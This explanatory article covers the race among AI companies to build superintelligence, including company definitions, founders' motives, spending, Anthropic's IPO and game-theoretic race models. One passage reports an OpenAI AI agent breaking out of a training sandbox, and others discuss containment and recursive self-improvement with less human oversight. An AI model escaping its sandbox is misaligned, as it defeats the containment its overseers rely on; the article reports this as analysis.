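# Competition among technology companies to build superintelligence, and public opposition to it

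## Who is building superintelligence, and what do they mean by it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and several other technology companies are competing to do so. Polls show that most Americans want AI development to go more slowly, as do many of the people doing the work. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower growth in what AI models can do, so that work on the risks has time to keep up, but both companies are still building AI.

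An older and more modest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies set different thresholds for it. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which announced a new superintelligence team at Microsoft, describes AGI as the point where an AI "can match human performance at all tasks" and superintelligence as going far beyond that.

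A system could meet either OpenAI's definition of AGI or Suleyman's without meeting the other. It would meet only OpenAI's if it did most paid jobs better than people but failed at some of the rest, and only Suleyman's if it matched people at everything without surpassing them. Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke of AGI's arrival around the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Whether they were right depended a good deal on the definition used.

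### How four companies describe the goal

Microsoft's version is the narrowest. Suleyman wants a "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that address particular problems, mostly within one domain, with limited autonomy. His main example is medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system reached 85% on diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on which, by his account, doctors score about 20% at best. Suleyman regards this as progress towards "medical superintelligence". A machine that diagnosed disease better than any doctor but could do little else would fit that term without being a superintelligence in the general sense. He also rejects talk of a race to AGI, though he concedes in the same essay that the work goes on under "immense competitive pressure".

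Amodei tends to avoid the word "superintelligence". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes of "powerful AI", and on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said "a country of geniuses in a data center" was just a few years away. The phrase describes a large population of expert minds working at once, which together could change the world even if no single one were beyond human comprehension.

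Meta's clearest recent description of superintelligence comes from its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. Superintelligence in this sense is general and a matter of degree, since a system could be twice as capable as people or a thousand times as capable.

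OpenAI has moved towards the same language. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote mostly about who would control the technology in *Our principles*. He said that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or power would be decentralised among people, and that OpenAI wanted to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". By 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were asking for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be.

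Because companies define superintelligence differently, two executives can both say they are building it, or both promise not to build it recklessly, and have quite different machines in mind. Microsoft could reach its stated goal with a set of specialised systems, which a law against general superintelligence might not cover. A limit of the kind OpenAI proposes needs an agreed way to measure how far ahead of people a model is.

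### "Super Intelligence" in government documents

The phrase has had another meaning in the United States since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The new term therefore covers spam filters as well as OpenAI's most capable model.

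The order applies to new documents from the executive branch, not to existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a definition for Congress to consider. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella found federal agencies using both terms, sometimes on the same web page.

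Capital letters and authorship are the best guide to which meaning is intended. In a federal document from after that date, "Super Intelligence" means AI of every kind, so the government's Super Intelligence Task Force, which has issued guidance to companies on compliance, deals with AI that businesses already use. In a company's essay or a researcher's paper, "superintelligence" in one word nearly always means the hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Confusing the two can change what a proposal covers. Giella also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. He was asking for a ban on something that does not yet exist, but under the government's definition the ban would cover AI already in use, including spam filters.

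### What the best models can do

A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the highest yet reached. As of December 2026, such models write most of the code at major AI companies. Four years earlier, they could barely write a coherent line of it, as Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. GPT-6 Astra brought large gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model stronger than Astra solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar award. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Landymore (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that this threw the mathematical world into disarray.

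These are superhuman results in particular fields. Amodei says AI is passing people "in domain after domain", which implies that it has not yet passed them in every domain.

AI research itself matters more to the race than any other domain. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. A model writes code and runs experiments that help its developers produce a better model, which can then do more of the next round, so the work speeds up. People still choose the problems and check the results, but in full recursive self-improvement, models would build more powerful successors without human involvement. Amodei wants the law to set speed limits that would prevent this.

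The companies have deliberately gone some way along this path. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", Axios reported. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that month, lists the next step, an automated AI researcher, among the company's aims, together with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". An intern presumably works under supervision, but it is harder to say how much supervision a full researcher would need or allow.

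Alignment is the work of making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Suleyman defines it more loosely as making a system "care" enough about people not to harm them, and separates it from containment, which means securing and controlling the system whatever its goals. A badly aligned model might do no damage as long as its containment held. Suleyman adds that a system that keeps improving itself would need to be aligned and contained repeatedly, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee safety. Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

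### Where a company can stop

A company could hold back at several points between deciding to build a frontier model and releasing it to the public.

1. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. It produces the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights has the model.
2. Later training turns this raw predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks. Developers use worked examples, human ratings and practice on problems with checkable answers. Much of the work on alignment happens here.
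3. Internal use begins when staff put the unreleased model to work, including on AI research.
4. In a limited release, selected customers or outside testers get access.
5. In a general release, anyone can use the model, usually through an app or a paid connection. Some developers publish the weights as well, and after that they cannot take the model back.

The stages overlap, since a company may sell one model, use a stronger one internally and pretrain a third. The value of a safety promise depends on which stage it covers. A promise not to release a dangerous model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but it does not prevent theft of the weights or stop the company from using the model to build the next one.

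Problems can also arise before a model is released. Constantin reports that in September an AI agent at OpenAI broke out of a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from real systems, and that the company responded by temporarily halting work on its strongest models. No release policy would have prevented the escape. Anthropic's measures of November 2026 also apply to early stages of development. The company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model internally to improve later ones.

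OpenAI argues for releasing models early, an approach it calls "iterative deployment", because society needs time to adapt to each level of capability and cannot adapt to systems it never sees. Altman traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights the company was nervous about publishing, a worry he now calls misplaced. On this view, a long gap between what a company uses internally and what the public can try is itself dangerous. The argument is weaker for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and Altman accepts that there may be periods when serious safety problems must be solved before work continues.

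### The companies and the distance between them

The main competitors are these:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does its frontier work in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- Microsoft, long OpenAI's largest backer, has had a superintelligence team of its own since November 2025.
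- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, is now part of SpaceX.
- Amazon trains its own models and is a major investor in Anthropic.
- Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, set out in 2024 with superintelligence as its only intended product.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) are among the leading Chinese developers, and all three have published weights for anyone to download.

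Some of these companies are further ahead than others. Stanciuc reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety agreement when Trump brought industry leaders to the White House on 29 September, as did Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the industry.

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. This is one competitor's estimate, and Amodei had a reason to stress how close the field is, because he was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice. Outsiders cannot easily check it because they can compare only the models they can use, and OpenAI's mathematical proof came from a model it had not released.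 If the estimate is about right, a company with a three-month lead would lose roughly half of it by stopping for six weeks while its rivals continued.

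## Why did the large companies join the race?

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence exist at least partly because their founders did not trust others to build the technology. Meta and Microsoft began pursuing superintelligence later, with large businesses to protect and far more money to spend.

### Distrust of whoever was ahead

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded to pursue AGI. Albergotti (2025) writes in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the purchase "in many ways kicked off today's AI race".

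In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

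Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder, Larry Page, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. He also testified that Page had not seemed to take the risks of AI seriously (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, and it needed a lot of money from the start to compete with Google. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them by email to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook (Fortune, 2024). On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to OpenAI's whole staff, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

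By 2017 the shortage was computing power. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk in an update that June that a big cluster of computers had once let a laboratory run more experiments, but not larger ones, so universities could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, and the smallest useful cluster was now 10 to 100 times bigger. Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI. That was still far more than a charity could expect to raise. OpenAI's non-profit took in less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

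The founders therefore discussed a for-profit company, and began to distrust one another. Musk wanted to be chief executive with majority control. Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. An email to Musk in The Tech Emails Files reads, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." Its point was that Musk should not be able to create one either. Musk left in February 2018, and OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*).

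Former OpenAI staff then founded rival companies. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that more clearly prioritized safety, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid", but he returned within days. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, left the following year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose founders said their business model would shield safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

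Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer when Altman was dismissed, now runs a competitor called Thinking Machines Lab. She said under oath that Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony explains why a colleague might distrust Altman, but it does not establish why she started a company.

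Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. He valued xAI at $250 billion when it merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. The Next Web reported that he admitted in court that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's technology, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Altman attributed Musk's conduct to "jealousy" in testimony reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

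Some of these founders had good reason to distrust other developers, but a worried researcher can also campaign for regulation or do safety work at a university. Starting a frontier company makes sense only if one also believes, as Altman wrote in his first email, that somebody will build the technology regardless. Each new company also gave the others one more rival to worry about. Google did not slow down in response to OpenAI, nor did OpenAI in response to Anthropic.

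### Meta buys its way back

Meta had run a respected AI laboratory since 2013 and published the weights of its Llama models, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by rebuilding all of the company's AI work around superintelligence. In June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

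Zuckerberg recruited researchers personally. Altman said on a podcast that month that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, the sum he and Brockman had once planned to raise for all of OpenAI. Altman was losing staff to Meta and had reason to make the offers sound absurd. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest, though he said a small number of people in senior roles had received offers on that scale.

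Zuckerberg gave his public reason on 30 July 2025 in a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted everyone to have their own, an assistant that would know them well and help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who wanted to direct superintelligence centrally at automating all valuable work. He also predicted that smart glasses, which can see and hear what the wearer does, would become people's main computing devices. Zuckerberg may well believe in this vision, but it is also the version of superintelligence that best suits Meta's business, because Meta sells smart glasses and makes nearly all its money from advertising that depends on knowing its users.

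Zuckerberg was franker about money in a podcast interview that September. He said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he saw a higher risk in building too slowly. If superintelligence were possible in three years and a company had built on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be poorly positioned for what he expects to be the most important technology there is. He added that OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies, unlike Meta, relied on investors to fund their data centres, and that those investors might stop providing money.

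### Microsoft gets out of a contract

Microsoft had stayed out because its partnership agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and capped how much computing power could go into any one model. Suleyman described the cap as "a big limitation" for a business as large as Microsoft, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

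Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's restructured for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

Nine days later, Suleyman launched the MAI Superintelligence Team. He had come to Microsoft in March 2024 from Inflection, the start-up he founded after DeepMind, and had brought several of its researchers with him. One of them, Karén Simonyan, became the team's chief scientist. Other members came from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft would keep using OpenAI's best models while it built its own, which Suleyman called "a best-of-both environment".

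Although his launch essay rejected talk of a race, he sounded more like a competitor in the interviews he gave that week. He told Goldman and Kahn that the team would work on "the absolute frontier" and that "we should accelerate", as long as it did no harm. "We are accelerationists," he said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. He expected the team to need a year or two to produce frontier models. He also said Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement because that was where performance gains would come from.

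A company that hires from its rivals, buys chips to catch up with them and wants AI to speed up its own research is racing, even if it calls this something else. Suleyman did describe limits, and told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

Microsoft also has a commercial reason for the "humanist" part. Albergotti, who thinks Suleyman's concern is genuine, points out that Microsoft's business customers are not asking for superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence that was extremely reliable. Microsoft can put a model that people can control into Office and Windows without hiring someone to monitor it. The safer design serves both safety and sales, so an outsider can infer little from Microsoft's choice about which mattered more.

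### Why spending too little looks more dangerous than spending too much

Zuckerberg's argument is common among his peers. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. He said that if Google built too many data centres, it could find other uses for them.

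Suppose, to use invented figures, that building too early wastes $200 billion, that arriving late costs $1 trillion in lost business, and that $p$ is the probability that superintelligence comes soon. A company that builds now expects to waste $200(1-p)$ billion dollars, and one that waits expects to lose $1000p$ billion. Building is cheaper whenever $p$ is more than one in six, so it can make financial sense even to an executive who thinks superintelligence will probably not come soon. This calculation includes only the company's own losses, not any harm that a badly controlled superintelligence did to everybody else.

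This works only if the $1 trillion is plausible, and for the large companies that figure mostly represents the value of businesses they already own. People who ask a chatbot a question instead of searching Google do not see the advertisements beside the search results. An AI agent that writes reports and fills in spreadsheets could make Microsoft Office less necessary. AI developers are among the biggest customers of Amazon's computer rental business. These existing businesses also pay for the companies' attempts to build superintelligence, which makes an expensive mistake easier to survive.

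It is harder to say how much a latecomer would lose. At Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei argued that most products compete on price but AI competes on quality, so the most advanced models will capture most of the value, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽 "AI 개발·배포 속도 조절하면서 성공하겠다"*. If he is right, the company in second place will capture little of it. But he also says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. When models are that similar, customers can switch between them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June, thanks largely to its early focus on business customers, but said the lead could be fleeting now that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI. If money can close the lead that quickly, a latecomer can also catch up.

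The companies are spending as if Amodei were right. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported that for 2026 Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion, 80% more than the year before. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

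By late October 2026, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments at those four companies and Oracle, which builds data centres for AI developers. The total includes equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, so it is not all due soon, and some of it is unrelated to AI. But a company that has signed a long lease must pay the rent whether or not it trains a new model.

### What slowing down would cost

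Anthropic's accounts show how tight finances can be for a company with no older business to support it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. In September, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reported steep losses. Mowshowitz explains that a loss of about $80 billion arose because Anthropic's rising value forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors, which makes the losses less alarming. The company took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, and had $131 billion on hand.

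But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 80 times what Sutskever once thought the hardware for AGI would cost. 정 puts them at about $900 billion and quotes Amodei as saying that the payments are spread over many years and that the company can afford them given its cash and earnings.

Whether Anthropic can afford these commitments depends on its growth. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue is about $67 billion a year, so the commitments equal 12 or 13 years of revenue. If revenue grew by 45% a quarter for another year, they would equal about three years' worth. A company that stopped improving its models would owe the same money and could lose the growth it was relying on to pay. Anthropic probably has some room, since it could use spare computers to serve customers or do safety research, or rent them to others. A pause of a few weeks would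 matter little on this scale, but a pause of two years might matter more.

The plan also assumes that AI will increasingly build AI. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is often sympathetic to Anthropic's stated aims, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He was at least partly wrong about that, because a month later Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks without waiting for anyone else. But the delay was short, and it doesn't contradict his account of the business plan.

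### Selling shares in a dangerous technology

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026. Its prospectus leaked in September and became public on 26 October. More than 90 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. In them, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

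Investors still paid $83 a share, above the proposed range, in a sale that raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). No company had raised more in an initial sale, although SpaceX's June listing reached $85.7 billion after its banks sold extra shares. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day of trading, 19 November.

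The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) notes that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, and that the warning concerns systems developed without adequate safeguards. A company that discloses a danger is also harder to sue over it later. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Amodei has been much starker elsewhere, putting the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

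Anthropic's shareholders now have a reason to want faster growth, but less power than usual to demand it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to weigh the public good against profit. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Anthropic tells investors that they may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Pressure to grow faster is more likely to come through the share price, which determines the value of employees' stock and how cheaply the company can raise its next $80 billion.

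Anthropic also faced pressure from the opposite side. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became tied to the public markets and people's retirement savings. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against superintelligence, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to prospective investors that it was a "competitive advantage".

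On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He told CNBC that AI had made the company like a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and that perhaps it should go 90 and use the rest of the gain for safety. At 90, it would still be going 50% faster than before. Huamani reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

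By contrast, Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had a lot to do on safety, alignment and working with governments. He said this would be an "ill-advised moment" to list (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said he did not know how anyone could arrive at an estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction from AI (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*).

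Safety may well have been the reason OpenAI put off selling shares. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned with a warning that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and it was a bad week to sell shares in AI. But Anthropic had also filed to go public first, in June. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that analysts argued investors might not have the appetite for two large AI listings at once, which gave OpenAI a reason to wait that it would rather not publicize. Waiting also spares OpenAI from publishing its accounts and its own list of dangers. The decision delayed a sale of shares, not a model.

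### Which motives are sincere?

Every company gives an admirable reason for building superintelligence, and would do so whether or not it was the real reason, because admirable reasons attract staff and calm regulators. People's private writing and the sacrifices they made for their principles are better evidence of their motives.

Altman's 2015 email does well on this test. He had no company to defend, was not writing for the public, and gave the same two reasons he later gave publicly: fear of Google and the belief that nobody could stop AI. A month later he proposed that researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built, which would remove "some of the conflict". Four years later, OpenAI had a for-profit arm with shares. The early idealism seems to have been real, but it gave way when the project needed capital.

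In 2017, while the founders were deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting the terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). His stake is now worth about $30 billion. When Musk's lawyer asked about it in court, Brockman replied that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission", gentic.news reported. The notes show that he was thinking about money while choosing OpenAI's structure, but they don't disprove his answer, because a person can care about both and he listed control before money.

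Musk says he acted to keep AI out of the wrong hands. But he wanted control of OpenAI for himself, and when he did not get it, he built a for-profit competitor.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Huamani notes that the pledge is voluntary, and Dario Amodei's fortune stood at $22.7 billion on the evening of the listing. Anthropic faced a better test of its principles earlier in the year, when it refused to let the American military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic lost business over a principle about what customers may do with its models, but that is little evidence of how fast it is willing to build them.

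The hope of curing disease is the motive with the longest record. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind gave away its predictions for some 200 million proteins, which a company interested only in money could have charged for. But AlphaFold is a specialised system, and so is the diagnostic tool that Suleyman describes as a step towards medical superintelligence. Wanting cures is a reason to build more systems like these. It is a reason to race towards general superintelligence only if general systems would find cures so much sooner that the benefit would justify the added danger. Some investors believe this. In a manifesto quoted by Albergotti, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

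Most of the other reasons depend on the last one, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more can defend building AI only by believing that it will arrive anyway and will be safer if they are involved. The belief is convenient because it excuses almost anything short of recklessness, and every company that acts on it makes it a little more true. Amodei and Altman now ask for limits that would bind all frontier companies, which is what people who sincerely felt trapped would do, although they give up little by asking until somebody accepts. Microsoft's history counts against the view that no company can stay out. It had the money, chips and researchers to pursue AGI, but for years it stayed out because a contract required it to.

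## How does competition make a company move faster than it wants to?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every other company and country joined in. "I think so," he said. He had already said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that slower progress "may be a good thing". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that slowing down would be better for the world, but he thought it would be very hard to hold rivals to an agreement to do so. Both companies kept building AI. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back.

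### Two companies and a prize of 100

Suppose two equally matched companies compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would destroy the prize for both. Each can go slowly or race. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of real risks.

If both companies go slowly, each wins half the time and the chance of disaster is 2%, so each can expect 0.98 × 50 = 49. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 10%. The racer can then expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 and the other company 0.9 × 20 = 18. If both race, each again wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is 18%, so each can expect 0.82 × 50 = 41.

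| What one company can expect | Its rival goes slowly | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slowly | 49 | 18 |
| It races | 72 | 41 |

Each company gains 23 more by racing than by going slowly, whatever its rival does, so both race. They end up with 41 each, when they would have had 49 each if both had gone slowly. This happens even though neither has misjudged the danger or wished the other harm. Promising each other to go slowly would not help, because a company that believed its rival's promise would still gain 23 by breaking its own.

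So far, a disaster costs a company only the prize it might have won. Now charge each company a further loss, $L$, if disaster happens. This could stand for damages, prison for its managers, or the value those managers place on their own lives and everybody else's. Racing adds 8 percentage points to the chance of disaster, whether the rival is slow (from 2% to 10%) or racing (from 10% to 18%). It is therefore the best reply only as long as

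$$23 > 0.08L, \quad \text{or} \quad L < 287.5.$$

Once $L$ exceeds 287.5, nearly three times the prize, each company does better by going slowly whatever its rival does, and the dilemma disappears.

That threshold depends on what a company believes about the risk. Suppose both companies dread disaster equally, with $L$ at 500, but one thinks the chances of disaster are only a quarter of those above (0.5%, 2.5% and 4.5%). It calculates that racing gains 28.25 and adds 2 percentage points of risk, so it will race unless $L$ is more than 1,412.5. The worried company goes slowly while the optimistic one races, which leaves the worried company with what it believes is a 10% chance of disaster and only a one in five chance of winning. The more optimistic company therefore determines how much danger both of them face. Real executives also disagree about the risk. Amodei's estimate of the chance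 that AI destroys humanity starts at 10%, while Sam Altman doubts that anyone can give such a figure.

Amodei's estimate seems to imply a very large $L$, yet Anthropic is still in the race. One explanation is that in the example the danger is the same whoever wins, while a company that considers its rivals reckless may believe disaster is less likely if it wins. For that company, a larger $L$ can be a reason to go faster. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google, and Anthropic's founders had similar doubts about OpenAI.

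In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher writing on the forum LessWrong models the race as a different game. Doing nothing is worth zero to both sides, and whoever builds superintelligence first wins if they can control it and dooms everyone if they can't. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below 10%, and if doom is 99 times as bad, the chance must be below 1%. But when a rival is building anyway, joining in adds no danger, because only the first superintelligence matters, so a company might as well try to win.

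In what game theorists call a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms deciding when to stop. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, the firms are in a stag hunt, and each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

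Hassabis's answer fits either game, since in both a company would choose a pause that bound everyone. If nobody could enforce the pause, a company in a stag hunt would still stop if it could see that its rival had stopped, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would use the opportunity to get ahead. An agreement therefore mainly needs good verification in a stag hunt, but it also needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma.

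### Why more rivals can mean less safety

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates OpenAI. In this model, each team chooses how careful to be, whereas the two-company example offers only two speeds.

Each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$ between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

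A high $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. When $\mu$ is low, a team can overtake more skilful rivals by reducing safety slightly.

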